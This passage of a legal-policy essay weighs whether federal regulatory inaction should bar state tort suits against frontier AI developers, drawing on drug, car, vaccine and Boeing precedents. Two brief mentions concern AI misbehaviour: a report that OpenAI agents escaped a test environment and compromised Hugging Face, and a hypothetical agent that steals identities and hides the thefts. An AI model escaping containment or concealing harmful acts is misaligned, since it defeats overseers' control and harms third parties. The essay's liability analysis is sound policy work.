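The stroke patient will need care for the rest of her life, and no fine under the state laws on frontier models would pay for it. Vladeck writes that when Congress has deliberately taken tort claims away, it has generally offered a federal remedy instead, as it did with the compensation fund for victims of the 11 September attacks. Barring claims because an agency had not acted would provide no such remedy.

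Tort law compensates unevenly, though, because someone hurt by a careful developer's model gets nothing in a negligence suit. Congress could answer the compensation argument by creating a fund, which might well pay victims sooner and at lower cost, but not by barring their claims without providing another source of compensation.

### Care before any rule exists

A developer has a duty of care even before an agency notices a hazard. According to Lawfare, existing law requires a company to take reasonable care toward everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk, so the hospital's patients are covered even though they never used the model. This duty matters because, as Mendelson (2008) explains in *The Omniscient Agency Myth*, officials can act only on what they know, and the company that makes a product usually knows of a danger first.

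The market gives developers some reason to protect their customers, who can switch to a competitor, but the stroke patient has no such leverage. Weil, a law professor who wants liability to be the main way of governing AI, thinks suits are most useful for people in her position. He adds that liability does not require the country to agree on how dangerous AI is. A regulator has to settle that question before it imposes a costly rule, whereas a developer that thinks the danger is exaggerated can act on that belief and pay damages if it is wrong.

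The wait for a federal rule may be long. For *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026) questioned 24 American experts in early 2025, and the group thought comprehensive federal action was unlikely within five to ten years. The AI-driven hacking of 2026 may have changed some of their views since then.

Even people who want to keep the existing law disagree about how much care it demands. Weil thinks the negligence inquiry is too narrow. When an SUV hits a pedestrian, courts consider whether the driver was drunk or speeding, but never whether the trip was worth making or a lighter car would have done. Similarly, he expects courts to examine whether a developer followed established safety practices, but not its decision to build such a capable model.

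Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), disagrees. Pennsylvania's highest court held in 2014 that a drug company is negligent if it sells a drug it should know is too harmful for anyone to take. Lord Reid, a judge in Britain's highest court, wrote in 1951 that people should not play cricket on a ground if they cannot do so without creating a substantial risk. Ramakrishnan has found no case in which an AI developer argued in its defence that nobody could have prevented its model's behaviour. Developers have argued that they took reasonable precautions, which is a question for a jury. Ramakrishnan seems to be right on this point, and the patients' claim that the developer should have held the model back would survive.

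Weil's argument is stronger when nobody can name the precaution the developer failed to take. Suppose a user tells an AI agent to start a profitable internet business, and the agent steals strangers' identities and hides the thefts. The user is innocent, and the victims may be unable to say what the developer should have done differently. A Rhode Island bill that Weil helped design would make the developer pay if a person who did the same thing would have committed a tort, and if neither the user nor any company that modified the agent intended or could have foreseen the agent's conduct. Ramakrishnan would reach a similar result within negligence law by letting a jury infer the developer's carelessness from the agent's behaviour.

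### What comes out in discovery

In discovery, which takes place before a trial, each side must hand over relevant documents and answer questions under oath. The patients could demand the developer's internal tests of the model's hacking ability, its emails about the release date, and any record of why it decided against an identity check. CAISI can't compel a developer to produce any of these.

Vladeck describes litigation as a feedback loop in which suits uncover information that an agency then uses. When the Consumer Product Safety Commission said in 2006 that its new mattress-fire rule would displace tort suits, Commissioner Thomas Moore objected that if the rule was wrong, "the fastest way we will find out is through people bringing lawsuits".

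The suits against OpenAI show what plaintiffs look for. According to Ramakrishnan, the complaint by Adam Raine's parents alleges that the company squeezed months of planned safety evaluation into a week so that it could launch a model a day before Google's. But a complaint comes before discovery, so this allegation is not something that discovery uncovered. Most cases also settle, as *Garcia* did, and settlements often keep the documents private.

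Ramakrishnan raises a more troubling objection against his own side. A company that tests its model for dangerous abilities creates evidence that it knew about them, and that evidence can expose it to punitive damages, the extra money a court awards to punish a defendant. The company therefore has a reason not to test. Drug and chemical makers have the same incentive, but regulators require much of their testing. AI developers face no comparable requirement, and the public depends on them to find out what their models can do.

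He suggests that legislatures add damages when a developer failed to look for a harm, failed to disclose it, or did not use independent auditors, but he doubts that this would be enough. Barring suits would remove this reason not to test, but developers would also have less reason to act on the results.

### Standards that change with the cases

*Standing to Challenge Regulatory Failure in the Age of Preemption* (Kolodin 2015) compares how courts and agencies correct their mistakes. Courts see the same kinds of injury year after year, and a judge who adjusts a doctrine risks little more than an appeal. An agency that wants to change a rule has to study the subject, take comments, answer them and usually defend the result in court. Kolodin draws on the law professor Thomas McGarity, who wrote in 1992 that this process had ossified. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration produced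 its first asbestos standard in six months in 1972, but its later health standards took more than five years. McGarity thought that an agency that had been through this process once would be reluctant to revisit the rule.

If the rule also displaces tort law, an outdated standard binds the whole country until the agency or Congress changes it. Kolodin imagines the tenant of a mobile home that gives off formaldehyde. She can't sue the manufacturer, because federal construction standards preempt her claim. She can't sue the housing department over its weak standards either, because a court would probably find her connection to its decision too remote. Kolodin would let people in the tenant's position sue the agency when it neglects a duty to keep its rules up to date. That would not help the stroke patient, because Congress has given no agency a duty to write rules for frontier models.

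The law professor William Buzbee prefers federal floors to ceilings for this reason. If a federal floor for AI safeguards is too low, a state court can still find a developer careless for doing no more than the minimum. If the same weak standard is a ceiling, only the federal government can correct it. But states cannot loosen a floor that is too strict, and when the floor is about right, a jury can still demand too much. So Buzbee's preference makes most sense where weak protection would do more damage than excessive caution. That is plausible for attacks on hospitals, but less so if excessive caution keeps security tools from the people who defend hospitals.

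In *Preemption Hard Look Review, Regulatory Interaction, and the Quest for Stewardship* (2009), Buzbee proposes that judges require an agency claiming to displace state law to show its evidence and address contrary arguments. Judges would give the agency more latitude if it had first invited public comment. An agency that had done nothing about AI-assisted hacking would have no evidence to show.

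### What an industry gains from one agency

Regulatory capture occurs when an agency's decisions shift toward the interests of the industry it oversees, which can happen without bribery. Vladeck thought the officials behind the preemption campaign were sincere, but many had come from the regulated industries and expected to return to them, and they saw regulation as those industries did.

Kolodin identifies three advantages that companies have over the people their products injure. Companies are few and have a lot at stake, so they organise more easily. They hold the information the agency needs, so officials deal with them constantly. They can also challenge a rule that binds them in court, while a person who only faces more danger without the rule usually can't sue. An agency is therefore more likely to be sued for writing a strict rule than for writing none.

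If an agency's silence also barred tort claims, developers could avoid liability by keeping the agency from finishing a rule. They would not need to win a favourable one, which would create a public record that journalists and judges could examine. Understaffed agencies leave rules unfinished even without industry pressure. Vladeck counted about 100 professional staff at the FDA monitoring some 3,000 prescription drugs after approval, compared with more than 1,000 who mainly reviewed new ones.

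Buzbee goes further and calls industry requests for preemption inherently antiregulatory. That label is unfair to a company that wants one demanding national standard instead of fifty different ones, but it fits a request to bar state claims without setting a federal standard.

State courts are harder to capture than a federal agency because there are so many of them and each jury hears only one case. Companies can still lobby state legislatures to cap damages, and plaintiffs' lawyers lobby too, partly because of their fees. But a developer that wanted the same protection from state courts would have to win it in state after state, rather than from one federal agency whose easiest course is to do nothing.

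### The limit that a developer's assets set

Tort law is weakest as a backstop where frontier models are most dangerous, because a company cannot pay more than it has. Suppose a precaution lowers the chance of a harm of size H by d, and courts can reach assets worth A.

- The precaution is worth d × H to society.
- It is worth d × min(H, A) to the developer, where min(H, A) is the smaller of the harm and the assets.

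Suppose a developer with $50 billion in reachable assets could cause a $500 billion harm, and a precaution would cut the chance of that harm by one percentage point. The precaution is worth $5 billion to society but only $0.5 billion to the developer. If it costs $2 billion, a developer that considers only its own finances will skip it, although society would gain $3 billion on net. Reachable assets may also be much smaller than the company's stock market value, since its shares would collapse after such a disaster.

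The problem disappears when the harm is below the limit. If the attack on the hospital system costs $1.2 billion, the same precaution is worth $12 million to both society and the developer. If federal inaction bars the claim, the precaution saves the developer nothing in liability, whether the harm is above or below the limit, and only the developer's reputation and conscience are left to restrain it.

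The choice of liability rule changes the incentive a little. A strict liability rule makes a developer pay for harm even if it was careful, while a negligence rule does not. Ramakrishnan prefers negligence because, under that rule, a developer facing ruin can improve its chance of escaping liability by taking more care. He gives an example with a possible harm of $200 billion, a developer worth $5 billion, and three levels of safety spending. The two right-hand columns below follow from his figures.

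| Safety measures | Cost | Chance of the harm | Expected harm to society | Expected payment under strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $4 billion | $100 million |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2 billion | $50 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1 billion | $25 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $200 million | $5 million |

Society does best if the developer takes the comprehensive measures. Under strict liability, the developer does best with the basic ones, which cost it $60 million including the expected liability payment. Under negligence, it would take the advanced measures if juries would then excuse it, because those cost only $50 million. Ramakrishnan thinks negligence would also give it a significant incentive to take the comprehensive measures. On his own numbers that incentive is too small, because those measures cost twice what the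 developer could expect to lose by taking no precautions at all. If juries required the comprehensive measures, the developer would go back to the basic ones and risk being held liable.

### Attackers, missing plaintiffs and delay

A developer that could pay damages might still never have to. When criminals used the model, the patients must persuade a court that the developer is responsible for the criminals' actions, and they must also show which model the criminals used. Ramakrishnan expects judges to dismiss some misuse suits early, and thinks they may be right to, because a capability that helps attackers can help defenders more. If only one such suit in five succeeds, the developer's incentive falls from $0.5 billion to $0.1 billion.

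Some harms leave nobody able to sue. Relatives can usually bring a claim for a death, but a pandemic may kill whole families and may be impossible to trace to a model. At the extreme, no court would be left to hear the case. Weil accepts in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that most of the expected harm from AI lies in disasters too large for compensation to be feasible.

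Suits are also slow. Jeanne Sprietsma died in 1995, and it took until 2002 for the Supreme Court to decide merely that her husband's claim could go ahead. Ramakrishnan warns that, in the interval, a developer that expects a ruinous judgment has little more to lose, so it may gamble on a rushed, risky release that could earn enough to save it. *Catastrophic Liability* concludes more generally that tort law needs regulation alongside it because it acts only after harm occurs.

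### Weil's proposal and compulsory insurance

Weil would address the asset limit by collecting the money earlier, through punitive damages in smaller cases that a developer can afford. Courts would set these damages to reflect the larger disaster that the same conduct risked. AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024) calls these smaller cases "nearly catastrophic". A possible example comes from July 2026, when, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *LawAI Partners With CSIS Wadhwani AI Center* (2026), OpenAI agents escaped their test environment and compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

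Suppose a careless release carries a one in 1,000 chance of the $500 billion disaster, of which the developer could pay only $50 billion. The expected harm it would never pay for is one thousandth of the remaining $450 billion, or $450 million. Suppose the same carelessness also has a one in ten chance of causing a smaller incident for which somebody sues and wins. A $4.5 billion punitive award in that case would add the missing $450 million to the developer's expected liability before any disaster, and the developer could afford to pay it.

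This ingenious answer has several problems. Somebody has to estimate the chance of a disaster that has not happened, and experts' estimates differ by very large factors. Courts normally award punitive damages only for recklessness or worse, so a legislature would probably have to change the rule to allow them for carelessness. The Supreme Court said in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few awards of ten or more times the compensatory damages will be constitutional. If the smaller incident did $100 million of damage, the award Weil proposes would be 45 times that.

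Developers might also learn to prevent the small incidents without making the large one less likely, for instance by blocking only the route the agents used to escape. In a reply to comments on *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil concedes this and says the damages should depend heavily on how closely the smaller harm is tied to the larger risk. That correction is right in principle, but the court would then have to estimate a second quantity that nobody knows how to measure.

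Compulsory insurance changes the formula by raising the amount that victims can collect. If the developer had to carry $100 billion of cover, victims could collect $150 billion, and the precaution would be worth up to $1.5 billion to the developer and its insurer together. Weil's current package, which he presented at Harvard in February 2026, combines strict liability and punitive damages with insurance requirements that grow with a model's dangerous abilities, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk*. The scheme depends on how insurers set premiums, because charging developers the same premium regardless of their safeguards would weaken their incentive to take precautions.

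It also depends on insurers being willing to sell cover. According to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), insurance brokers generally expect existing policies to cover most or all of the AI losses seen so far, so the hospital attack may be insurable. But the Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), which proposes strict liability for catastrophic harm, describes that harm as too large for any insurer to absorb. Strict liability would spare victims from having to prove carelessness, but it would not provide the money to compensate them.

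A bar on state claims would also defeat the reply that relies on insurance. Weil and Arnold (2025) told a California working group that insurance probably will not work without liability. A developer would have no reason to buy coverage against claims that nobody can bring, and its insurer would have no reason to inspect its safeguards.

Ramakrishnan has changed his mind about how much tort law can do. In 2024 he wrote that it was too early for detailed regulation and that the country should build on tort law instead. He now thinks that dangerous abilities are emerging, and that outside experts or officials need legal power to check developers' work before anyone is hurt. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, rejects the idea that lawsuits should only fill gaps until regulators arrive. Barring claims because a regulator has not acted would conflict with both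 views, since it would remove lawsuits before the oversight Ramakrishnan wants is in place.

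## Evidence from drugs, cars, vaccines and other regulated products

The two sides also disagree about facts. Vladeck and Weil think lawsuits uncover dangers that regulators miss and push companies towards safer products. Schwartz, Silverman and Ball think suits punish companies for making useful products and that juries often get the science wrong. Makers of cars, drugs, vaccines and medical devices have faced both regulators and juries for decades, and their experience supports part of each view.

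### The ignition switch

Brooke Melton died in 2010 when her 2005 Chevrolet Cobalt crashed in Georgia. The car's ignition switch turned so easily that it could slip out of the "run" position while the car was moving, which shut off the engine and disabled the power steering, power brakes and air bags.

NHTSA, the federal car safety regulator, had already considered the air bag failures. In September 2007 the head of its complaint-screening division proposed an investigation of Cobalts and similar Saturn Ions. By then the agency had evidence from 29 complaints, four deaths and two special crash investigations, according to The Safety Record's *GM and NHTSA's "Magic Formula"*. Its defects office decided the reports were not worth pursuing, according to a congressional memo described by Government Executive (2014). In 2010 the office reviewed the Cobalt again and found too little evidence for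 a formal investigation, although its teams had examined three crashes, according to Just Auto's *GM recall complaint data handled improperly by NHTSA*.

The Transportation Department's inspector general later audited these decisions, and *Reforming Automobile Defects Investigations* (The Regulatory Review, 2015) describes the findings. In 2007 General Motors (GM) had sent the agency a report on a fatal crash that named the ignition switch as a possible cause, and the staff overlooked it. The people interpreting the agency's statistics had no training in statistics. In 2012 and 2013 GM sent 13 more air bag reports on Cobalts, and the office still opened no investigation.

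The staff did have many complaints to review. The Center for Auto Safety, an advocacy group, quotes the auditors' count of 9,266 complaints about the recalled models between January 2003 and February 2014. Only 72 of them mentioned an injury, and three mentioned a death.

Melton's parents sued GM. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution reports that data from the car's recorder showed that the key had moved to the "accessory" position and that the engine had stopped three to four seconds before the crash. The family's case then depended on Mark Hood, a Florida engineer profiled in NSPE's *Florida PE Helps Solve GM Ignition Switch Mystery* (2014). Hood compared switches and found that GM had made the switch in newer cars harder to turn without changing the part number.

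Raymond DeGiorgio, a GM engineer, approved the new switch in April 2006. He denied under oath that he had changed it, according to MPR News' *Engineer's 'switch from hell' began GM recall woes* (2014). Anton Valukas, a lawyer GM hired to investigate, thought it highly likely that the company's own inquiry would have finished much sooner if colleagues had known of the change, according to Automotive News Europe's *Blame for 'switch from hell' falls heavily on one GM engineer* (2014).

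GM began the recall in February 2014 and eventually recalled 8.7 million vehicles in the United States. Early reports put the death toll at 13. The DOT Office of Inspector General's *Inadequate Data and Analysis Undermine NHTSA's Efforts* linked the switches to more than 110 deaths and 220 injuries. Galasso and Luo's *When does product liability risk chill innovation?* (2019) gives 124 deaths and 275 injuries, and puts GM's penalties and settlements at about $2.5 billion.

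NHTSA had twice considered the air bag failures and declined to investigate. If decisions of that kind barred state claims, a judge might have dismissed the Meltons' suit before Hood examined a switch. But the case is weaker evidence that liability makes companies careful. GM's outside lawyers warned it by 2011 that it might face punitive damages, according to a summary of the internal inquiry published by the Senate Commerce Committee, and the company still took about three years to recall the cars.

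An AI developer could create the same confusion by updating a model without changing its name. The hospital patients would then need the developer's records to learn which version the criminals had used. The parallel is weaker in other respects. Hood could compare two switches side by side and had years of similar crashes to explain, but the first serious attack with a frontier model might come without a comparable series of smaller failures.

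### What lawsuits find, and what they need

Supporters of tort law cite similar cases. *The Truth about Torts*, an advocacy paper by Funk, Shapiro and colleagues (2007), describes the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device that killed women and seriously injured thousands of others. Its maker needed no federal approval to sell it. Lawsuits forced it off the market, and Congress responded in 1976 by giving the FDA power to review medical devices.

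Such cases can't show how often regulators miss hazards, because Funk and colleagues chose ones in which the courts identified the hazard before regulators did. A fair count, which nobody appears to have made, would also include hazards that agencies dealt with before anybody sued and suits that found nothing.

Better evidence comes from a database that the FDA kept out of public view. Between 1999 and 2019, the agency let makers of about 100 kinds of device send it summaries of malfunctions and injuries instead of individual public reports. The hidden database received 5.8 million reports, compared with 8.2 million in the public one. Galasso and Luo (2024), in *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, matched both sets to lawsuits against 45 leading device companies. More public reports made a suit more likely, but more hidden reports did not, because plaintiffs' lawyers search the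 FDA's public files for cases.

So lawsuits partly depend on the regulators they are supposed to back up. They work better against hazards that an agency has on file but has not acted on than for uncovering hazards that nobody has reported. This matters for AI because California's frontier law exempts individual incident reports from public records requests. A lawyer for the hospital patients could not search the state's files for earlier intrusions involving the same model, and would have to file suit first and then ask for the developer's records.

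### Silicone breast implants

Lawsuits can also succeed before scientists know whether a product caused the harm. The FDA could regulate breast implants from 1976 but did not call on manufacturers to prove them safe until 1991. By then many women believed that leaking silicone had given them immune and connective tissue diseases. Juries made large awards, the FDA took most silicone implants off the market in 1992, and Dow Corning, a leading manufacturer, filed for bankruptcy in 1995.

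In 1999 a panel of the Institute of Medicine, which advises the government on health, found no good evidence that the implants caused such diseases, but it confirmed that they often ruptured or required further surgery. The FDA let silicone implants back onto the general market in 2006. The Manhattan Institute, a think tank critical of the tort system, says the courts had in effect required manufacturers to prove that the implants were absolutely safe, which no scientist could do. That criticism is largely fair. Since 1993 federal judges have had to check that expert testimony rests on sound methods before a jury hears it, and many states have adopted similar rules.

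But the FDA and the manufacturers share the blame. Companies had sold the implants for decades without the studies that could have settled the question, and the FDA had not asked for them. A bar based on the FDA's inaction would have protected the manufacturers from good claims about rupture as well as bad ones about disease.

A jury in the hospital case would face a different scientific problem. The hospital's logs could show fairly directly that the attack shut its systems down. It would be harder to show what the model contributed, because skilled criminals might have broken in without it. The developer would want experts to test whether they could have, but a jury that had just heard from the stroke patient might assume the model made the difference.

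### Vaccines and the 1986 scheme

The best example of liability driving out a useful product is the combined vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough. Parents blamed it for seizures and brain damage. According to the Supreme Court in *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011), they filed nine suits against its makers between 1978 and 1981, and more than 200 a year by the mid-1980s. Two of the three American manufacturers stopped selling it. The third, Lederle, estimated its potential liability at 200 times its annual sales of the vaccine, and its production problems in 1984 caused a national shortage.

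Many of those claims were probably mistaken. In 2006 researchers tested 14 patients whose brain damage doctors had attributed to the whooping cough vaccine, and found that 11 had a genetic mutation linked to a severe childhood epilepsy.

Congress responded in 1986 with a compensation scheme. An injured person must first claim from a federal fund, financed by a tax on each dose, and need not prove that anyone was careless. The fund has paid out more than $5 billion. People who reject the result can still sue on some grounds, but the Supreme Court held in *Bruesewitz* that they cannot argue that the manufacturer should have designed the vaccine differently.

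Supply recovered, and a whooping cough vaccine with fewer side effects became available for American infants in the 1990s. Galasso and Luo cite work by the economist Amy Finkelstein, who linked three policies that favoured vaccines to a 2.5-fold increase in clinical trials of new ones. Only one of these policies was the compensation scheme, and the others raised demand, so the figure is weak evidence about the effect of liability alone. Shortages returned in 2001 and 2002, while manufacturers still had their legal protection.

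Vaccines show that liability can threaten a market with few suppliers, and frontier AI is such a market. If two of the three companies selling the best tools for finding security flaws withdrew them, hospitals would suffer. But the leading AI developers earn far more from their models than Lederle earned from its vaccine, so they have more reason to stay in the market. Vaccine makers' protection also came with FDA licensing and a fund for the injured, and a bar based on a regulator's inaction would include neither.

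### The supplier that left

A study of implant materials supports developers more strongly. Vitek, the leading maker of artificial jaw joints, went bankrupt in 1990 after its implants began to break up inside patients. DuPont, which had supplied about five cents' worth of polymer for each device, then faced 651 suits from 1,605 implant recipients and their spouses. It won every case that went to trial, but the litigation took ten years and cost more than $40 million.

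In 1993 DuPont announced to customers that it would stop supplying makers of permanent implants. Other suppliers also left the market, and in one industry survey about 60 per cent of suppliers said they were unwilling to sell to implant makers. Galasso and Luo compared patents for implants with patents for other medical devices before and after 1990. They left out jaw and breast implants, where demand might have fallen for other reasons. Patenting of the remaining implants fell by 36 per cent relative to other devices. It also fell relative to patenting by foreign implant makers, who had better access to other suppliers.

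Patents are an imperfect measure, since some of the missing inventions might have been useless or harmful. The study estimates the cost of the lost devices to be at least $4.1 billion a year, without subtracting any injuries they might have caused. In 1998 Congress exempted suppliers who took no part in designing or making the implants, and patenting recovered gradually four to five years later.

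Galasso and Luo suggest that AI could follow the same pattern, because large companies supply general-purpose inputs to many small firms that would go bankrupt after a disaster. Suppose a start-up builds a program for triaging stroke patients on a frontier model, the program fails, and the start-up has no money to pay damages. The patients would sue the developer, which might then stop selling to health companies. Liability creates this risk, and barring state tort claims would reduce it.

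The comparison fits the hospital attack less well. DuPont sold an ordinary material, told customers that it was not made for medical use and had no control over what they did with it. A frontier developer trains the model, decides which requests it refuses and can monitor how people use it. If the patients' complaint concerns those choices, the developer is closer to Vitek, which the 1998 law would not have protected, than to DuPont.

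### How much liability is too much

Viscusi and Moore (1993), in *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation*, tested the wider claim that liability discourages new products. They compared liability and research spending at large American manufacturers in the 1980s. For the average firm, liability costs raised research spending relative to sales by 15 per cent, probably because companies looked for safer designs. At very high levels of liability, the effect was negative. Because the study compares different firms over a short period, some of the link may arise because inventive firms attract more lawsuits.

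The economist Viscusi later took a gloomier view of the evidence in *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer?* His main worry is that courts treat unfamiliar risks more harshly than familiar ones. When he asked state judges to choose between an old drug that killed one patient in 100,000 and a new one whose death rate was estimated at one in 150,000 but was less certain, 57 per cent preferred the old drug. He also found that mock jurors imposed punitive damages on a carmaker that had weighed costs and benefits just as NHTSA does, which supports Ramakrishnan's fear that companies have reason not to examine their own risks.

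Viscusi also compared states that allow punitive damages with those that do not, and found no sign that the awards reduced accidents, toxic spills or other harms. This finding weakens the case for Weil's plan to deter catastrophes with large punitive awards, although Weil's awards would follow a formula, unlike most of those in Viscusi's data.

He also relies on Paul Rubin and Joanna Shepherd, who associated state laws limiting tort suits with 24,000 fewer accidental deaths between 1981 and 2000, excluding road deaths. They suggested that cheaper medicines and safety equipment explained the decrease. Their result is hard to apply to AI because some of the laws they studied were associated with more deaths, and someone outside the transaction, like the stroke patient, gains little from a lower price.

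### What happens while a suit is running

The device study that used the hidden FDA reports covers 37 large groups of cases against 16 companies, with more than 215,000 claims. During litigation, which usually lasted about seven years, a defendant became about 40 per cent less likely to introduce a new device in the disputed category. The drop was about half as large for competitors in that category. The companies' patenting did not fall, and product introductions recovered from around the second year after the litigation ended. Some firms may have delayed new devices because plaintiffs can try to use a redesign as evidence that the old product was defective.

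Devices introduced during and after litigation had fewer reported deaths and injuries than earlier ones, and defendants filed more safety-related patents. Galasso and Luo had no data on how many patients used each device, so lower use could explain part of the drop in reports.

They found no slowdown in the defendants' other product categories, which is reassuring for a company that makes both pacemakers and artificial hips. An AI developer may sell essentially one model to everyone, so it has few unaffected categories. Seven years also spans several generations of models. If a developer delayed a safer version for even a few months because its lawyers feared plaintiffs would compare it with the old one, hospitals would be left exposed. Courts could reduce the problem by firmly excluding evidence of later improvements, as federal courts generally do when a plaintiff offers it to prove a defect.

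### Regulation without suits, and suits without regulation

In *Regulating the Innovators* (2025), the economist Parker Rogers examines what happened when the FDA relaxed its rules for established types of device. The FDA moved some moderate-risk devices, such as ventilator tubing, to a category that mostly requires manufacturers only to register. Their makers also lost a legal defence based on having met the FDA's requirements, so they faced less regulation but more liability. Serious injuries and malfunctions fell, with the improvement concentrated among larger companies, which could not escape a large judgment through bankruptcy. When the FDA relaxed the rules for another group whose makers had already lost the defence, safety did not change detectably, which suggests that liability caused the earlier improvement.

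This is the best evidence that tort law can do some of a regulator's work. The leading AI developers are large, so suits should influence them too, at least for harms smaller than their assets. But Rogers studied mature products, and engineers already understood how those could fail. He found that relaxing review while people are still discovering what can go wrong may increase risk. Frontier models are at that stage, so his results support Ramakrishnan's view that developers need outside checks before release as well as liability afterwards.

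*Riegel* made the opposite change, closing off many suits over devices that had passed the FDA's strictest review. Galasso and Luo found that litigation over those devices fell after 2008 compared with other risky devices, and that the remaining suits no longer slowed new products. *Responses to Liability Immunization* (Gentry and McMichael 2020) found that approvals rose more for high-risk categories than for low-risk ones. Approval counts don't show whether companies released good devices they had been holding back or became more willing to take risks with patients' safety.

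The evidence on generic drugs after *Mensing* is thinner still, and nobody seems to have compared patients' injuries before and after the ruling. The concern is that no company now has much reason to watch an old drug for new dangers. Mendelson cites a medical journal article reporting that the FDA's label changes often trail the evidence by several years. By then the original brand may no longer be sold. Allison Zieve of the advocacy group Public Citizen testified that 45 per cent of generics sold had no branded version left on the market. In 2013 the FDA proposed letting generic manufacturers strengthen their own warnings, partly to restore the incentive that *Mensing* had weakened, but it withdrew the proposal in 2018.

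Each of these products remained subject to regulatory review, liability or both. Devices that gained protection from suits under *Riegel* had passed a demanding review, while devices that did not go through that review became more exposed to suits. Generic drugs still need FDA approval. If federal inaction barred state tort claims, frontier models would face neither review nor liability, a combination that none of these studies covers. The closest evidence is Rogers's finding that large companies took more care when liability increased, which gives some reason to expect less care if liability disappeared.

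### Delegation at Boeing

Nobody has a direct measure of regulatory capture, but the Boeing 737 MAX case provides some partial ones. Two of these aircraft crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases, flight software that relied on a single sensor had repeatedly pushed the nose down.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) may appoint a manufacturer's own employees to check that an aircraft meets the rules. The Transportation Department's inspector general reported in 2020 that the agency had at first delegated 28 of the 737 MAX's 87 certification plans to Boeing, and by November 2016 had delegated 79 of 91. A House committee found a 2016 Boeing survey in which 39 per cent of respondents who did this work said they had perceived undue pressure. After the first crash, FAA staff estimated that without a fix the MAX might have 15 more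 fatal accidents over the fleet's lifetime. The agency let it keep flying while Boeing worked on the software.

These figures measure dependence, which is not quite the same as capture. The FAA had delegated work to manufacturers for decades, including the roughly nine years up to 2018 in which American airlines had no accident that killed a passenger. Deceit also played a part. Boeing admitted in 2021 that two of its pilots had misled the FAA about the software.

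Lawsuits did little to expose this. Congress, prosecutors and journalists brought out most of the internal messages. In the Ethiopian cases, Boeing accepted liability for compensatory damages in 2021 and the families gave up punitive damages, so no jury decided how careless the company had been. The families still received compensation through the suits, and the FAA's certificate did not prevent that.

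A federal AI regulator would probably depend on developers even more than the FAA depends on Boeing, because only a few companies know how to build frontier models and they would employ most of the people qualified to inspect them. The FAA could check delegated work against decades of accident reports and detailed engineering standards, which an AI agency would lack.

Delegation would be particularly risky because a mistake that a deferential reviewer let through would reach every user at once, much as the software flaw was in every MAX. A developer can correct a hosted model faster than Boeing could modify aircraft, but only if somebody notices the mistake and has a reason to act on it. If injured people could not sue, a developer that had already persuaded its regulator would have less reason to look for mistakes.

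## Compromise rules and what the bills in Congress say

Congress could choose among several rules that fall between barring every state claim over a hazard that regulators have ignored and allowing all of them. Some of these rules already apply to other products. A rule that works well when the regulator is active can work badly when it is idle, so the important question here is how each rule would affect the stroke patient if the agency never acted.

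### Rules between a full bar and none

Most states already follow some version of the mildest rule, under which compliance with federal standards is evidence for the jury but not a complete defence. Texas goes further and presumes that a manufacturer is not liable if it complied with a mandatory federal standard. The injured person can defeat the presumption by showing that the standard was inadequate or that the company withheld information from the government. The presumption applies only if the standard governed the risk that caused the injury, so an AI developer could not invoke it for a hazard that no standard addresses. Michigan went much further in 1995, when it made FDA approval close to a complete defence for drug makers, but it repealed that law in 2023.

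Developers object that the evidence rule still lets a jury ignore years of expert work. That complaint is fair when such work exists. If the agency has not acted, the rule gives the developer no evidence to offer, which seems right. But the developer's lawyer might still tell jurors that the government had examined these models and seen no need for a regulation, and jurors could easily give that claim more weight than it deserves.

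In *Products Liability Preemption* (2008), Catherine Sharkey, a law professor at New York University, proposed that courts look more closely at what the agency considered. A judge would determine whether officials had weighed the particular risk in the lawsuit, and would check the agency's account of its reasoning against the record. If CAISI had rulemaking power and had studied only biological weapons, the hospital patients' claims about hacking would go ahead. If it had examined identity checks and rejected them as harmful, a claim that the developer should have used them would probably fail, but a claim about broken monitoring would not.

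Sharkey's test is the best of the general tests because it protects real expertise and gives silence no effect. But judges would have to decide how much thought counts as consideration. A developer could send an agency thousands of pages with a paragraph on hacking somewhere in them, and later cite that paragraph as evidence that the agency had considered the hazard. The test would work better if the developer had to show that the agency reached a conclusion about the hazard, not merely that it received a document about it.

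Congress could avoid that inquiry by barring claims only where a final rule covers the hazard. The federal vehicle safety statute treats state standards in roughly this way, displacing them only when a federal standard "is in effect" for the same aspect of a vehicle's performance. Under such a clause, inaction would not bar claims, and developers who want protection would have a reason to ask for a rule. Developers would reply that rules take years, as the one on automatic braking did, and that careful companies would face juries in the meantime.

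A weak rule is a bigger concern for patients. If the agency required developers only to publish a paragraph on cyber risk, the developer would argue that a final rule now covered hacking. To prevent this, Congress would have to specify that a rule displaces only claims about the kind of precaution it addresses, so that a publishing rule could not defeat a claim about safeguards.

A bar that lapses when the agency misses a deadline gives developers some of that time. Congress used one in 2016, when it revised the Toxic Substances Control Act, which regulates industrial chemicals. Once the EPA has defined the scope of its study of a high-priority chemical, states generally cannot adopt new restrictions on it until the EPA publishes its evaluation or its deadline passes, whichever comes first. Congress excluded tort suits from this pause.

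If the same device were applied to tort claims, the statute would also need to revive barred claims at the deadline and extend the time to sue. Otherwise, if the agency had six months to act and the stroke patient was injured in the fourth, she would lose her claim because the agency was late. The agency could also preserve the bar by issuing a minimal rule on the last day.

#### Protection for audited developers

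A safe harbour protects a company that has met a named standard. Ohio's 2018 data breach law gives a company sued for failing to protect personal information a defence if its security programme reasonably follows a recognised framework, such as NIST's. No regulator had to make those frameworks compulsory first. Ball's certification proposal for AI is a safe harbour of the same kind.

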